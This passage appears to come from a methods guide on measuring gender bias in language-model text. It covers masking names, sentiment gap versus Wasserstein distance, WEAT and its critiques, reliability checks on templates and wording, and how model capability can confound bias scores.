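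Details outside the text can also affect a judge's scores. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave recent models four documents under different filenames and found that a document got a higher mark with a person's name in the filename than with no label. In one comparison with an Asian-coded name, the average difference was zero because large differences on individual documents cancelled out. The experiment didn't test gender, but its results are a reason to remove names from filenames and headers as well as from the text.

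The author's gender is a separate source of error. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used more than a million posts whose authors had labelled their own emotions. Across many types of classifier, including language models, error rates were higher for posts by men. This matters little for a test in which a model writes all the text, but it does matter for a company that scores its users' messages.

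### Masking and other checks

The most direct remedy is to mask gender before scoring, as Sheng and colleagues did with the placeholder "XYZ". The researcher has to replace pronouns, titles and words such as "actress" as well as first names, because a remaining "her" would still reveal gender. They should also check a sample by hand for other clues, such as a mention of maternity leave. After scoring, the researcher restores the labels and compares the scores for female and male names.

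*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* tests whether masking gendered words changes the result. GPT-4o first compared messages for women and men on 19 features, such as directness and affection. The researchers then replaced the gendered words with neutral ones and had GPT-4o judge the messages again. The correlation between the two sets of results was about 0.99, so GPT-4o was mostly responding to the rest of the wording. The correlation could be this high even if masking had shifted the results for every feature by the same amount, so comparing the averages would also be useful.

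The same study shows how to deal with a judge that favours whichever text comes first. The judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, and gives a score from −3 to +3. If the true difference is $d$ and the first text always gets a bonus of $c$, the scores are $d + c$ and $-d + c$. Half the difference between them is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(d + c) - (-d + c)\big] = d,$$

and the bonus disappears.

Masking works well for sentiment, regard, warmth and competence, which mean the same thing whoever the text is about. It doesn't work for sexism, because a judge has to know that the text is about a woman to recognise a stereotype about women. "XYZ needs someone to protect XYZ", for example, could be about a child or a witness in a trial. For such labels, the researcher can instead show the judge a female and a male version of each text. If the judge flags only the female version, a person still has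 to decide whether the judge is biased or has correctly recognised sexism.

Using several classifiers is an easy further check. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) scored the neutrality of models' sentiment with both VADER and a neural network, and both ranked the models in broadly the same order. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't validate a gap between names, because two classifiers can share a bias towards women or towards men and still rank models alike.

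Human ratings are the best available check, though they have limits. In the study by Ayesh and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the same label as people (low, neutral or high) in 86% of cases for trust, 80% for sociability and 63% for competence. A much smaller model trained on the human ratings reached 74% for competence. Newer, larger models weren't reliably better, and adding examples to the prompt often made the results worse. The study used tweets, which are often sarcastic, so appraisals may be easier to score. Still, a company that cares about competence shouldn't assume that a leading model can measure it.

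A judge can also rank texts correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. In the social-attraction study, 198 people rated the same six profiles as the models did, and their average ratings correlated with the models' at 0.98. Yet the difference between the most and least attractive types of profile was about a third larger in the models' ratings. On that basis, a gap of 0.4 points in the models' ratings would correspond to about 0.3 points in people's.

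For a name test, the people who check the classifier's scores should see masked texts for both female and male names. The researcher should then compare the classifier's errors for the two groups. Errors that are equally large in both directions in both groups add noise, but a classifier that scores texts for female names too high and texts for male names too low will produce a gap even if the texts don't differ.

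### Matching the score to the specification

The appraisal company's claim is about how the chatbot describes an employee's work, so the closest score is competence, with the share of agentic sentences as a second measure. Overall sentiment would also count praise for Claire as a delight to work with. Checking for demeaning drafts requires separate labels for sexist content and a person to review them.

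The table matches six specifications to scores. The sentences are invented, and each is one that the score could easily misread.

| What the specification is about | Suitable score | A sentence it could misread |
|---|---|---|
| Whether stories are equally cheerful after female and male names | Sentiment | "Claire was thrilled to be ignored yet again." (The sarcasm may count as positive.) |
| Whether the text makes readers think less of the person | Regard | "Claire was the prettiest director the firm had ever had." (The compliment may hide the belittling.) |
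| Whether appraisals or letters give equal credit for ability | Competence and agentic language | "Claire pushed her plan through, and nobody could stand her for it." (She seems capable, but the text punishes her for it.) |
| Whether the model portrays women as more caring than men | Warmth | "Claire, the nurse on duty, comforted the patient." (This may be a description of her job.) |
| Whether the text expresses hostile or benevolent sexism | Separate labels for each, with gender visible | "Claire made coffee for the men, who thanked her warmly." (It makes no general claim about women.) |
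| Whether the model gives women the supporting tasks | A count of who does what | "Claire told the men to make their own coffee." (A simple word count would link her with coffee.) |

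## Turn the scores into a measure of bias

Once the classifier has scored the texts, the researcher has one set of scores for female names and another for male names, and needs a formula to reduce them to a measure that can be compared between models. Two formulas can give opposite results from the same scores, because each counts a different kind of difference as bias. The formula is therefore part of the concept of bias being measured, and the specification of that concept should determine which formula the researcher uses.

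### Three ways to compare the same scores

The sentiment gap is the female mean minus the male mean. Its sign shows which group scores lower on average, but the same gap can come from a small drop in every text or a large drop in a few. If every text about a woman scores 0.02 lower than its male counterpart, the gap is −0.02. The gap is also −0.02 if one text in twenty scores 0.4 lower and the rest score the same as their counterparts.

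The difference in negative rates can separate those two cases. The researcher sets a threshold, counts every text that scores at or below it as negative, and subtracts the percentage of negative texts for male names from the percentage for female names, so a positive number here is worse for women.

The Wasserstein-1 distance compares the whole distributions. If each set of scores were a heap of sand spread along a scale from 0 to 1, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by how far it travels. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distance to compare models' answers to survey questions with people's. The distance suits this use because it counts a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" as smaller than a shift to "strongly disagree", whereas some other common measures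 treat all mismatches alike.

To calculate the distance, let $C_F(t)$ be the share of texts for female names that score $t$ or lower, and $C_M(t)$ the same share for male names. Plotted against $t$, each share gives a curve that rises from 0 to 1, called a cumulative distribution. The distance is the area between the two curves:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|C_F(t) - C_M(t)\right| dt.$$

Suppose that three invented models all write texts about men that score exactly 0.5, but write differently about women.

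| Model | Texts for female names | Sentiment gap | Difference in negative rates, threshold 0.4 | Difference in negative rates, threshold 0.3 | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% at 0.2, 40% at 0.5, 30% at 0.8 | 0 | +30 points | +30 points | 0.18 |
| B | All at 0.32 | −0.18 | +100 points | 0 | 0.18 |
| C | All at 0.68 | +0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

For model A, the mean female score is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the gap is zero. Between 0.2 and 0.5 on the scale, the female curve is at 0.3 and the male curve is at 0, so the area between them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the female curve is at 0.7 and the male curve is at 1, which adds another 0.09, for a total of 0.18. For models B and C, the curves are 1 apart over a stretch of 0.18, so the area is also 0.18.

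The distance has no sign, so it is the same for a model that is always more negative about women and one that is always more positive about them. It therefore can't support the claim that sentiment is worse for women. The gap has a sign, but it doesn't detect model A's bias at all. The negative rate does detect it, but its result for model B changes from the worst possible to no difference when the threshold moves from 0.4 to 0.3. A researcher should therefore fix the threshold before seeing any scores.

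All three measures come from the same pair of curves. The difference in negative rates is the height of the female curve above the male curve at one threshold. The Wasserstein-1 distance averages that height over all thresholds, ignoring its sign. The gap averages the signed height and then reverses the sign, so that a negative gap means bias against women. The distance is therefore never smaller than the absolute value of the gap, and the two are equal when the curves don't cross.

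The researcher can add the missing direction by reporting the area in two parts, one where the scores for women are lower and one where they are higher. Model A has 0.09 in each part. Model B has 0.18 in the first and none in the second, and model C has the reverse. The two parts add up to the distance, and the difference between them is the gap.

The gap suits a specification about average tone, where small differences add up over many texts. The negative rate suits a harm that a single bad text can cause. If a promotion committee rejects anyone whose appraisal falls below a certain standard, that standard is the threshold for the negative rate. The distance suits the norm of equal sentiment, under which any difference is a failure, including model A's more extreme stories about women.

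### How Huang and colleagues measured names

Huang and colleagues arrived at the Wasserstein-1 distance because they wanted to avoid choosing a threshold. A common fairness standard for yes-or-no classifiers, demographic parity, requires the same rate of positive results for every group. For sentiment scores, that rate depends on where "positive" begins, and a developer may not know where the users of a model will draw the line. The researchers therefore took the difference in rates at every threshold $\tau$ from 0 to 1 and averaged its size:

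$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left|P(S(x) > \tau) - P(S(\tilde{x}) > \tau)\right|.$$

This is the same quantity as the area between the curves. For the baker and the accountant, it came to 0.13.

They used 17 female and 17 male names that are common in the US, drawn from several ethnic groups. Each name went into ten templates, such as "My coworker, [name], is a" and "The manager said [name] is a". They generated 1,000 continuations per prompt, or 340,000 texts for each model. They tested GPT-2 and two models of their own, one trained on news articles and one on Wikipedia. A few of the female names, including Diamond, Asia and Raven, are also ordinary words, so a model could easily continue "In this news article, Asia" with a story about the continent.

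Three classifiers scored the texts: Google's sentiment service, a classifier based on BERT, and a simple program that counts opinion words. If a text has $p$ positive words and $n$ negative ones, the program's score is $p/(p+n)$, or 0.5 if the text has neither. On a sample of 100 texts, the correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for the BERT classifier and 0.67 for the word counter. The researchers included the word counter despite its lower accuracy because it has no learned associations with names.

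They then summarised the distances in two scores. The individual fairness score compares prompts that differ only in the sensitive word. Let $D_m(i,j)$ be the distance between the scores for two values $i$ and $j$ of the sensitive attribute, such as two occupations, in template $m$. With $K$ values there are $N = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and over $M$ templates the score is the average distance:

$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i<j} D_m(i,j).$$

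The paper mentions pooling names by gender only for the other score, so this one seems to compare every name with every other name. If so, 272 of the 561 pairs, nearly half, are two names of the same gender, such as Claire and Emily, and don't compare one gender with the other.

The group fairness score pools all the texts for each group and compares them with all the texts together. Write $Q_F$ and $Q_M$ for the distributions of scores for female and male names, and $Q$ for the combined distribution. The score is the average of two distances:

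$$\text{G.F.} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[W_1(Q_F, Q) + W_1(Q_M, Q)\big].$$

Because the two groups are the same size, the combined curve lies halfway between the female and male curves. The score is half the distance between those two curves, or 0.09 for each of the three invented models. Pooling can also hide differences between templates, such as the opposite results that Sheng and colleagues got from their respect and occupation prompts.

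Lower is better for both scores, which measure the size of a difference in sentiment but not its direction. GPT-2 did worse than the other two models in most comparisons, but the fairness scores for names don't show whether any of the models wrote more negatively about women. This fits what the researchers set out to test, since they call a model fair if the distance stays below a chosen limit $\epsilon$ for every swap, which is a version of the equal-sentiment norm. Problems arise when someone cites such a score as evidence that a model is biased against women.

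Random variation pushes a gap up as often as down, but it makes a distance larger on average because a distance can't fall below zero. If two sets of 1,000 scores come from the same distribution, spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance between them is about 0.014. With 50 scores in each set, it is about 0.06. A researcher can estimate the distance expected from chance alone by randomly reassigning the gender labels among the names many times and recalculating the distance each time.

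*Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a framework for choosing fairness tests to suit a particular use, still includes the measure, under the name "counterfactual sentiment parity". It also includes measures that compare the two texts directly, for example by the longest sequence of tokens they share. For these, it recommends masking gendered words first, so that "he drove his car" and "she drove her car" count as the same.

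### Scoring well by ignoring the name

Huang and colleagues also trained their models to reduce the distance. One method, embedding regularisation, penalised a model whenever swapping the sensitive word changed its internal representation of the prompt. The other, sentiment regularisation, penalised only the part of the change that a classifier linked to sentiment. Both methods lowered the bias scores, and stronger penalties usually lowered them further.

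The models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but their continuations were less relevant to the prompts. The researchers measured the percentage of continuations that were similar enough in meaning to the prompt. For occupations, embedding regularisation cut this figure in the news model from 17.9% to 5.9% at the strongest setting in the main results. The share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 1.8%. At an even stronger setting, the model continued prompts about new jobs as a sheriff and as a designer with almost the same irrelevant text about hiring at SureStart.

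A model can therefore bring the distance, the gap and the difference in negative rates to zero by ignoring the word that the test changes. What Claire did after the meeting needn't depend on her name, but a model that ignores the name may also stop mentioning it. In the Wikipedia model, the strongest embedding penalty cut the share of continuations that mentioned the name from 53.5% to 0.2%. Neither an employee nor her manager could use an appraisal that was no longer clearly about her.

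Sentiment regularisation did less damage. At a moderate setting in the news model, the similarity figure for names was 14.6%, up from 14.3% before the training, and mentions of the name stayed at 28%. Anyone who reports a fall in a bias score should also report a figure like this.

The researchers also had people rate 50 continuations for a designer and 50 for an accountant. By these ratings, sentiment regularisation reduced the distance from 0.333 to 0.056. With so few texts, chance alone might produce a distance of about 0.056, so the remaining bias could be close to zero.

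### The Word Embedding Association Test

A researcher can also look for an association between names and sentiment without generating text. Older language software gave each word one fixed vector, called a word embedding, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used these vectors to build the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Each vector had 300 numbers and was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

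The test relies on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To apply it to the claim about female names, let $X$ be a set of female names, $Y$ a set of male names, $A$ a set of pleasant words and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a single name $w$ is

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b}),$$

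which is positive if the name is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{SD}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}.$$

The numerator is a gap between two means, like the sentiment gap, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the associations across all the names. To test significance, the researcher repeatedly splits the names into two random groups and counts how often the difference between them is larger than the observed difference.

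Caliskan and colleagues modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People respond faster when two categories they associate, such as flowers and pleasant words, share a response. The table compares effect sizes from the two tests.

| Association | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers are more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
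| Musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names are more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young people's names are more pleasant than old people's names | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male names go with careers and female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The vectors reproduced every human association that Caliskan and colleagues tested. The researchers warn against comparing the effect sizes directly with those from human tests, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. The effect size of 1.81 for career and family therefore doesn't mean that the stereotype is more than twice as strong in the vectors as in people.

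The study is sometimes a starting point for claims about female names, but it didn't test whether female names were less pleasant than male ones. It compared names such as Amy, Joan and Lisa with names such as John, Paul and Mike only on career and family. The pleasantness tests covered race, age and the harmless comparisons, using pleasant words such as "joy", "love" and "wonderful" and unpleasant words such as "agony", "nasty" and "failure".

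Reusing those word lists for gender would need some care because the longer list of pleasant words includes "family", which the vectors already associate with women. Female names could score as more pleasant because of the stereotype that links women with family life.

Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, ran the missing test with larger sets of words for positive and negative emotions. Both genders' names were closer to the positive words. Male names were slightly more positive on the original list. On a much longer list of baby names, they first report no clear difference but later report the same slight advantage for male names. Either way, the evidence that the vectors disfavour women is weak.

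People seem to have the opposite bias. *Pro-female and anti-male biases are more influential than race and other factors* (Dolan, 2023) reports on research with nearly 6,000 people whose implicit associations were generally positive towards women and negative towards men. A researcher who assumed that word vectors always match human attitudes would have expected female names to score higher than male names.

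### Objections to the test

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. One of their proofs concerns word frequency. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors, which depends on their direction and length, divided by the product of their lengths. In the common kinds of word embedding they analyse, a vector's length depends on how often the word occurs in the training text.

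Suppose a name has an inner product of 6 with both a pleasant word and an unpleasant one, which makes it neutral by Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition. If the name's vector has length 3, the pleasant word's has length 4 and the unpleasant word's has length 5, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/15 = 0.4. WEAT then gives the neutral name an association of 0.1 with pleasantness. The problem is often small for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but they point out that nothing guarantees this for the pleasant and unpleasant words that a sentiment test needs.

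Name frequency can also affect WEAT scores. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, calculated WEAT scores from social media posts in different metropolitan areas. Scores that were more negative about Black people predicted anti-Black bias in an area, but only through how often the names appeared. Likewise, a difference in frequency between female and male names could look like a difference in pleasantness in a WEAT score.

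Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that if each set of target words contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two associations, because the denominator, the standard deviation, is always half that difference. They used this to get contradictory results about household objects. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the gender words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". Both results had the maximum effect size and counted as highly significant.

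Caliskan and colleagues always used sets of at least six words because individual words are ambiguous. But the same denominator applies to sets. If all the female names have nearly the same association and all the male names have another, the effect size will be close to 2 even if the two associations are only 0.001 apart. An effect size of 1.81 therefore indicates that the two sets of names barely overlap in their associations, but not that the difference is large enough to affect anything a model writes.

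WEAT can also understate bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the effect size can be zero even when individual words have clear associations. This happens, for example, if each set has one name close to the pleasant words and another close to the unpleasant ones, in matching amounts. The averages are then equal, as they are for model A. A researcher should therefore check the association of each name before relying on the effect size.

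Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA), which measures how far a word's vector extends along a direction such as the one from "woman" to "man", without dividing by the length of the word's vector. By this measure, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were no more gendered in the vectors than in the Wikipedia text used to train them. Stereotyped words were more gendered in the vectors on average. For example, "nurse" scored −0.19 in the text and −1.05 in the vectors, where negative means female.

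### Starting from a definition

The measures so far began with a convenient quantity, and arguments about what it meant came later. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, worked in the opposite order. They define social bias as the divergence between the associations that a concept has with different groups and the associations it would have in some reference case. Each part of the definition becomes a step in the calculation:

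1. Measure how strongly the concept is associated with each of the $k$ groups, which gives the numbers $s_1, \dots, s_k$.
2. Divide each number by their total, so that they become shares $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that add up to 1.
3. Add up the differences between these shares and the reference shares $q_1, \dots, q_k$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} |p_j - q_j|.$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts for each gender, and 60 of the texts for female names and 40 of those for male names are negative. Female names then have a 0.6 share of the negative texts, and male names have 0.4. If the reference is equality, or 0.5 each, the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the reference is the model's training text, where the shares were 0.65 and 0.35, the bias is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, and female names have a smaller share of the negative texts than they did in the training text. Researchers who disagree about the desired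 outcome can use the same formula with different references, so the calculation shows where they disagree.

The approach can also expose a faulty formula. Bommasani and Liang examined an earlier measure by Manzini and colleagues that, in a simple case, adds a word's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman". If "scientist" has a similarity of 0.4 to each, the sum is 0.8. If its similarity is 0.7 to "man" and 0.1 to "woman", the sum is still 0.8, even though the word is now much closer to "man". The formula therefore doesn't measure bias as defined, which depends on the difference between the two similarities.

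They then compared several measures with US employment figures for 104 occupations, using one set of recent word vectors and another covering each decade of the twentieth century. The table gives the rank correlations for gender.

| Measure | Recent figures | Figures by decade |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RIPA | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Manzini and colleagues | 0.19 | −0.65 |
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.42 | 0.83 |

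RIPA, which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed to fix WEAT's mathematical flaws, did much worse than WEAT. Bommasani and Liang suspect the problem is how RIPA extracts a single gender direction from several word pairs, whereas WEAT and their own measure take averages. The comparison also favours measures that reflect who does which job. Such measures are useful to a historian of work, but reflecting who does which job isn't evidence that a measure detects unkind treatment of women.

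The choice of measure also affected whether attempts to remove bias appeared to work. Bommasani and Liang checked eight cases in which researchers had altered word vectors to reduce bias against a group. Bias fell in all eight by the measure the researchers had targeted, but by Bommasani and Liang's measure it fell in one, stayed the same in one and rose in six. In the published version of their paper, Bommasani and Liang (2024) give no method for optimising their measure because they doubt that optimising it would make language technology less harmful.

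A formula that closely follows a definition has the same weaknesses as the definition. If the model in the invented example wrote only 6 negative texts about women and 4 about men, a tenth as many as before, the shares would still be 0.6 and 0.4 and the bias would still be 0.2. A divergence also has no direction, so 40 negative texts about women and 60 about men would again give 0.2. With two groups, a researcher can show the direction by reporting the female share minus its reference value.

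Even with a good definition of bias, we also have to choose which text to measure it on. WEAT assumes one vector per word, but in a modern language model a word's vector changes with the surrounding text. Bommasani and Liang argue that it makes no sense to give such a model's representations a single bias score, because their bias depends on the input text. For example, the gender bias of BERT's vectors will differ between newspaper articles and posts on a misogynistic forum.

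The appraisal company can derive its measure from its specification in the same way. The claim is about employees with identical notes, so for each set of notes the company should subtract the mean competence score under male names from the mean under female names, and average these differences over all the notes. A negative result supports the claim. Because the committee reads individual drafts, the company should also compare how often women's and men's drafts fall below the standard for promotion.

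Checking that no draft demeans anyone requires a separate rate for each gender, because if a chatbot demeans 3% of women and 3% of men, the difference between the rates is zero. The Wasserstein-1 distance is still useful as a warning. If it is well above what chance would produce while the average difference is near zero, the chatbot may be writing unusually good drafts for some women and unusually bad ones for others, and someone at the company should read the lowest-scoring drafts.

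## Check that the measure is stable and not confounded

The appraisal company's formula will produce a number even if that number doesn't measure bias. If the drafts score slightly lower for competence under female names, the company should check whether the gap remains after changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instruction to the chatbot. It should also check whether something other than gender bias could have caused the gap.

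### Checks on reliability

Psychologists test reliability by repeating a measurement with one detail changed. Van der Wal and colleagues adapted these methods to bias measures, and the table shows how the main ones apply to a test of female names.

| What to vary | What to compute | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The people who label a sample of texts | Agreement beyond chance, such as Cohen's kappa | The instructions are vague, or the raters understand the concept differently |
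| The templates | The gap in each template, and Cronbach's alpha if there are many models | The templates measure different things, or a few of them produce the whole gap |
| The wording of the prompt, in two parallel versions | The difference between the two gaps, or the correlation between models' scores on the two versions | The result depends on one phrasing |
| The random draw of continuations | The standard deviation of the gap over repeated runs | There are too few continuations |
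| The training seed | The gap in each retrained copy of the model | The measure is noisy, or chance events in training change how biased the model is |

Percentage agreement overstates raters' reliability when most texts are harmless. Suppose two people each flag 10% of the company's drafts as demeaning, and they agree on 90% of all drafts. If they had each flagged 10% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The company should read the disputed drafts before it blames the raters, because its definition of "demeaning" may be the problem.

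Cronbach's alpha treats each model as a person taking a test and each template as a question. It is roughly the average agreement between all the ways of splitting the test into halves. In its standardised form, for $k$ templates whose scores have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}.$$

Ten templates with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Fifty templates with an average correlation of 0.08 also give 0.81, so a long test can have a high alpha even when its templates hardly agree. Researchers should therefore report the average correlation too. The company has only one chatbot, so it can't calculate alpha across models, but it can list the gap for each template and check whether most of the gaps have the same sign.

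Repeating the same test shows how much the gap varies by chance, which gives a baseline for the other checks. More continuations make the gap steadier, but a steady gap may still be tiny. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) counts a model as biased only if the gap is statistically significant and gender explains at least 1% of the variation in scores. With equal numbers of texts for each gender and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each, 1% corresponds to a gap of about 0.06. The 1% threshold is only a convention. A company that knows the smallest gap that can change a promotion decision should use that gap as its threshold instead.

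A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order in which the model sees its data. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a study of word embeddings in which gender-bias scores hardly changed between seeds, and two studies of BERT in which they were inconsistent. The inconsistency could come from a poor measure or from real differences between the retrained models. Measuring each model twice helps to tell which. If the two scores for each model agree but scores differ between models, noise in the scoring can't be the main cause.

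Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model. If the developer has published copies from different stages of training, researchers can compare the scores of the last few, which should be nearly the same. The company can do neither, but it can repeat its test regularly, since a vendor may change a chatbot without telling its customers.

### What happens when the wording changes

Early template tests did badly on this check. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 40 variations, with similar meanings, of seven templates from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test of sentiment systems. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They ran the originals and the variations through a sentiment classifier they had trained.

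The verdict on gender bias changed for 13 of the 40 variations. Nine lost a statistically significant difference in favour of men, three gained one, and one reversed direction. The count of 13 probably exaggerates the instability, because a very small change can move a gap across the significance threshold, but the reversal is stronger evidence of instability than the other 12 changes.

The results varied more for a model that fills in blanks. With the template "[target] is [attribute]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. The tense of a verb should not affect how sexist a model is. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which covered fewer tasks but more models, reached consistent conclusions.

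Bias scores can vary between templates even when the templates have almost no content. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) measured gender bias in BERT for 20 random selections of occupations, using templates such as "This is the [blank]" and "The [blank] is here". If the templates were interchangeable, a selection that looked biased in one should have looked biased in the others. But the scores from "This is the [blank]" correlated with those from ten other templates at between −0.33 and 0.67. These scores were based on a vector that represented the whole sentence. When the paper used the vector for the inserted word instead, seven of the ten correlations were at least 0.63, so much of the disagreement came from the choice of vector.

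These models are old, and newer ones handle paraphrases better. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) ran a much larger test on eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept 200 stereotyped statements fixed and varied the task, the role the model was to play, whose perspective it should take, the emotional tone and the wording of the surrounding prompt. The test used 401 templates and produced 641,600 responses.

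In one part of the study, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of those changes would have happened without rewording, so on a subset of statements the researchers compared three different wordings with the same request repeated three times. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore occurred even when the wording stayed the same, although the researchers had set the models to make their output as predictable as possible.

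Changing the wording moved each model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed under four of the wordings and changed somewhat more under the fifth. The score may therefore be more stable for comparing two models than for measuring how biased a single model is.

Changing the task was more disruptive. Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of test, modelled on well-known benchmarks, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped ranks at least once. Some tests required the model to choose between options and explain its choice. In 31% of the responses, the choice counted as biased but the explanation didn't, while the reverse happened in only 3%. Scoring only the choices would therefore have shown far more bias than scoring only the explanations.

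The most useful result for planning a test is that spreading a fixed number of responses over many templates estimates the average across templates more accurately than using one template. With 200 responses per model, a single-template test missed the average over 360 templates by 10.6 percentage points on average and put 20.6% of pairs of models in the wrong order. Spreading the 200 responses at random over all the templates and statements reduced these figures to 1.9 points and 4.8%. That average isn't the models' true bias, because the researchers chose the templates rather than sampling them from real use. Only 20 of the 200 statements were about gender alone, so the exact figures may not apply to names.

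Spreading the budget over many templates helps for the same reason as using many names. If the sentiment gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 between templates, a test with one template has a typical error of at least 0.05, however many continuations it uses. With 25 templates, the error from the choice of templates falls to 0.05/√25 = 0.01.

A stability check can also pass because of a fault in the software. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang describe errors in their own tests of five safety benchmarks. They had relabelled the answer options to see whether models' scores would change, but for two benchmarks the new labels never reached the model. The prompts for those two were identical to the originals, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable. In another case, the software could interpret only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest as wrong. Researchers can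 catch such errors with little effort by saving the exact text the model received, confirming that it changed, and counting the answers the software couldn't read.

### When a weak model looks fair

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a test made of copies of a single question would be perfectly consistent. A classifier that always scores texts lower when they contain "she" will produce the same false sentiment gap every time. Reliability checks can't detect these problems, so researchers also need to check discriminant validity.

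For bias measures, the most common thing to confuse with bias is how capable the model is. Consider an invented test in which a model reads about two equally good employees, a woman and a man, and chooses one for promotion. A weak model understands only some of the questions and chooses at random in the rest. If it understands a share $c$ of the questions and chooses the man in a share $p$ of those, it chooses the man overall with probability

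$$cp + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + c\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions understood, $c$ | 20% | 95% |
| Share of men chosen when it understands, $p$ | 60% | 56% |
| Share of men chosen overall | 52% | 55.7% |

The weak model looks fairer because its random answers dilute its bias. To correct for this, the researcher can add pairs in which one employee is clearly better. If a model understands a fraction $c$ of the questions, always chooses the better employee in those, and guesses on the rest, its accuracy on these pairs is $a = c + (1-c)/2$, so $c = 2a - 1$. The weak model would be right 60% of the time, so $c = 0.2$. Dividing its 2-point lean towards men by 0.2 gives the 10-point lean in the questions it understood.

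Which figure to report depends on the specification. Employees judged by the weak model would face the 52%, along with many arbitrary decisions. The 60% better indicates what might happen if the developer improved the model without reducing its bias. The same problem arises with free text, because a model whose text soon drifts off topic will have a small sentiment gap.

Weak reasoning can also make a model look more biased. BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, note that a biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. They ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with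 rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

A model's knowledge can have a similar effect. In another benchmark, models use a list of attributes, including gender and race, to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. A model that has learned more about existing pay inequality may make predictions that differ more between groups, and so get a worse fairness score.

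The simplest check is to test many models and correlate their bias scores with their scores on ordinary tests of ability. This correlation can be hard to interpret because model size affects nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the few underlying abilities researchers extract from many benchmark scores are often stand-ins for size. Comparing models of similar size and ability helps but leaves fewer models to compare.

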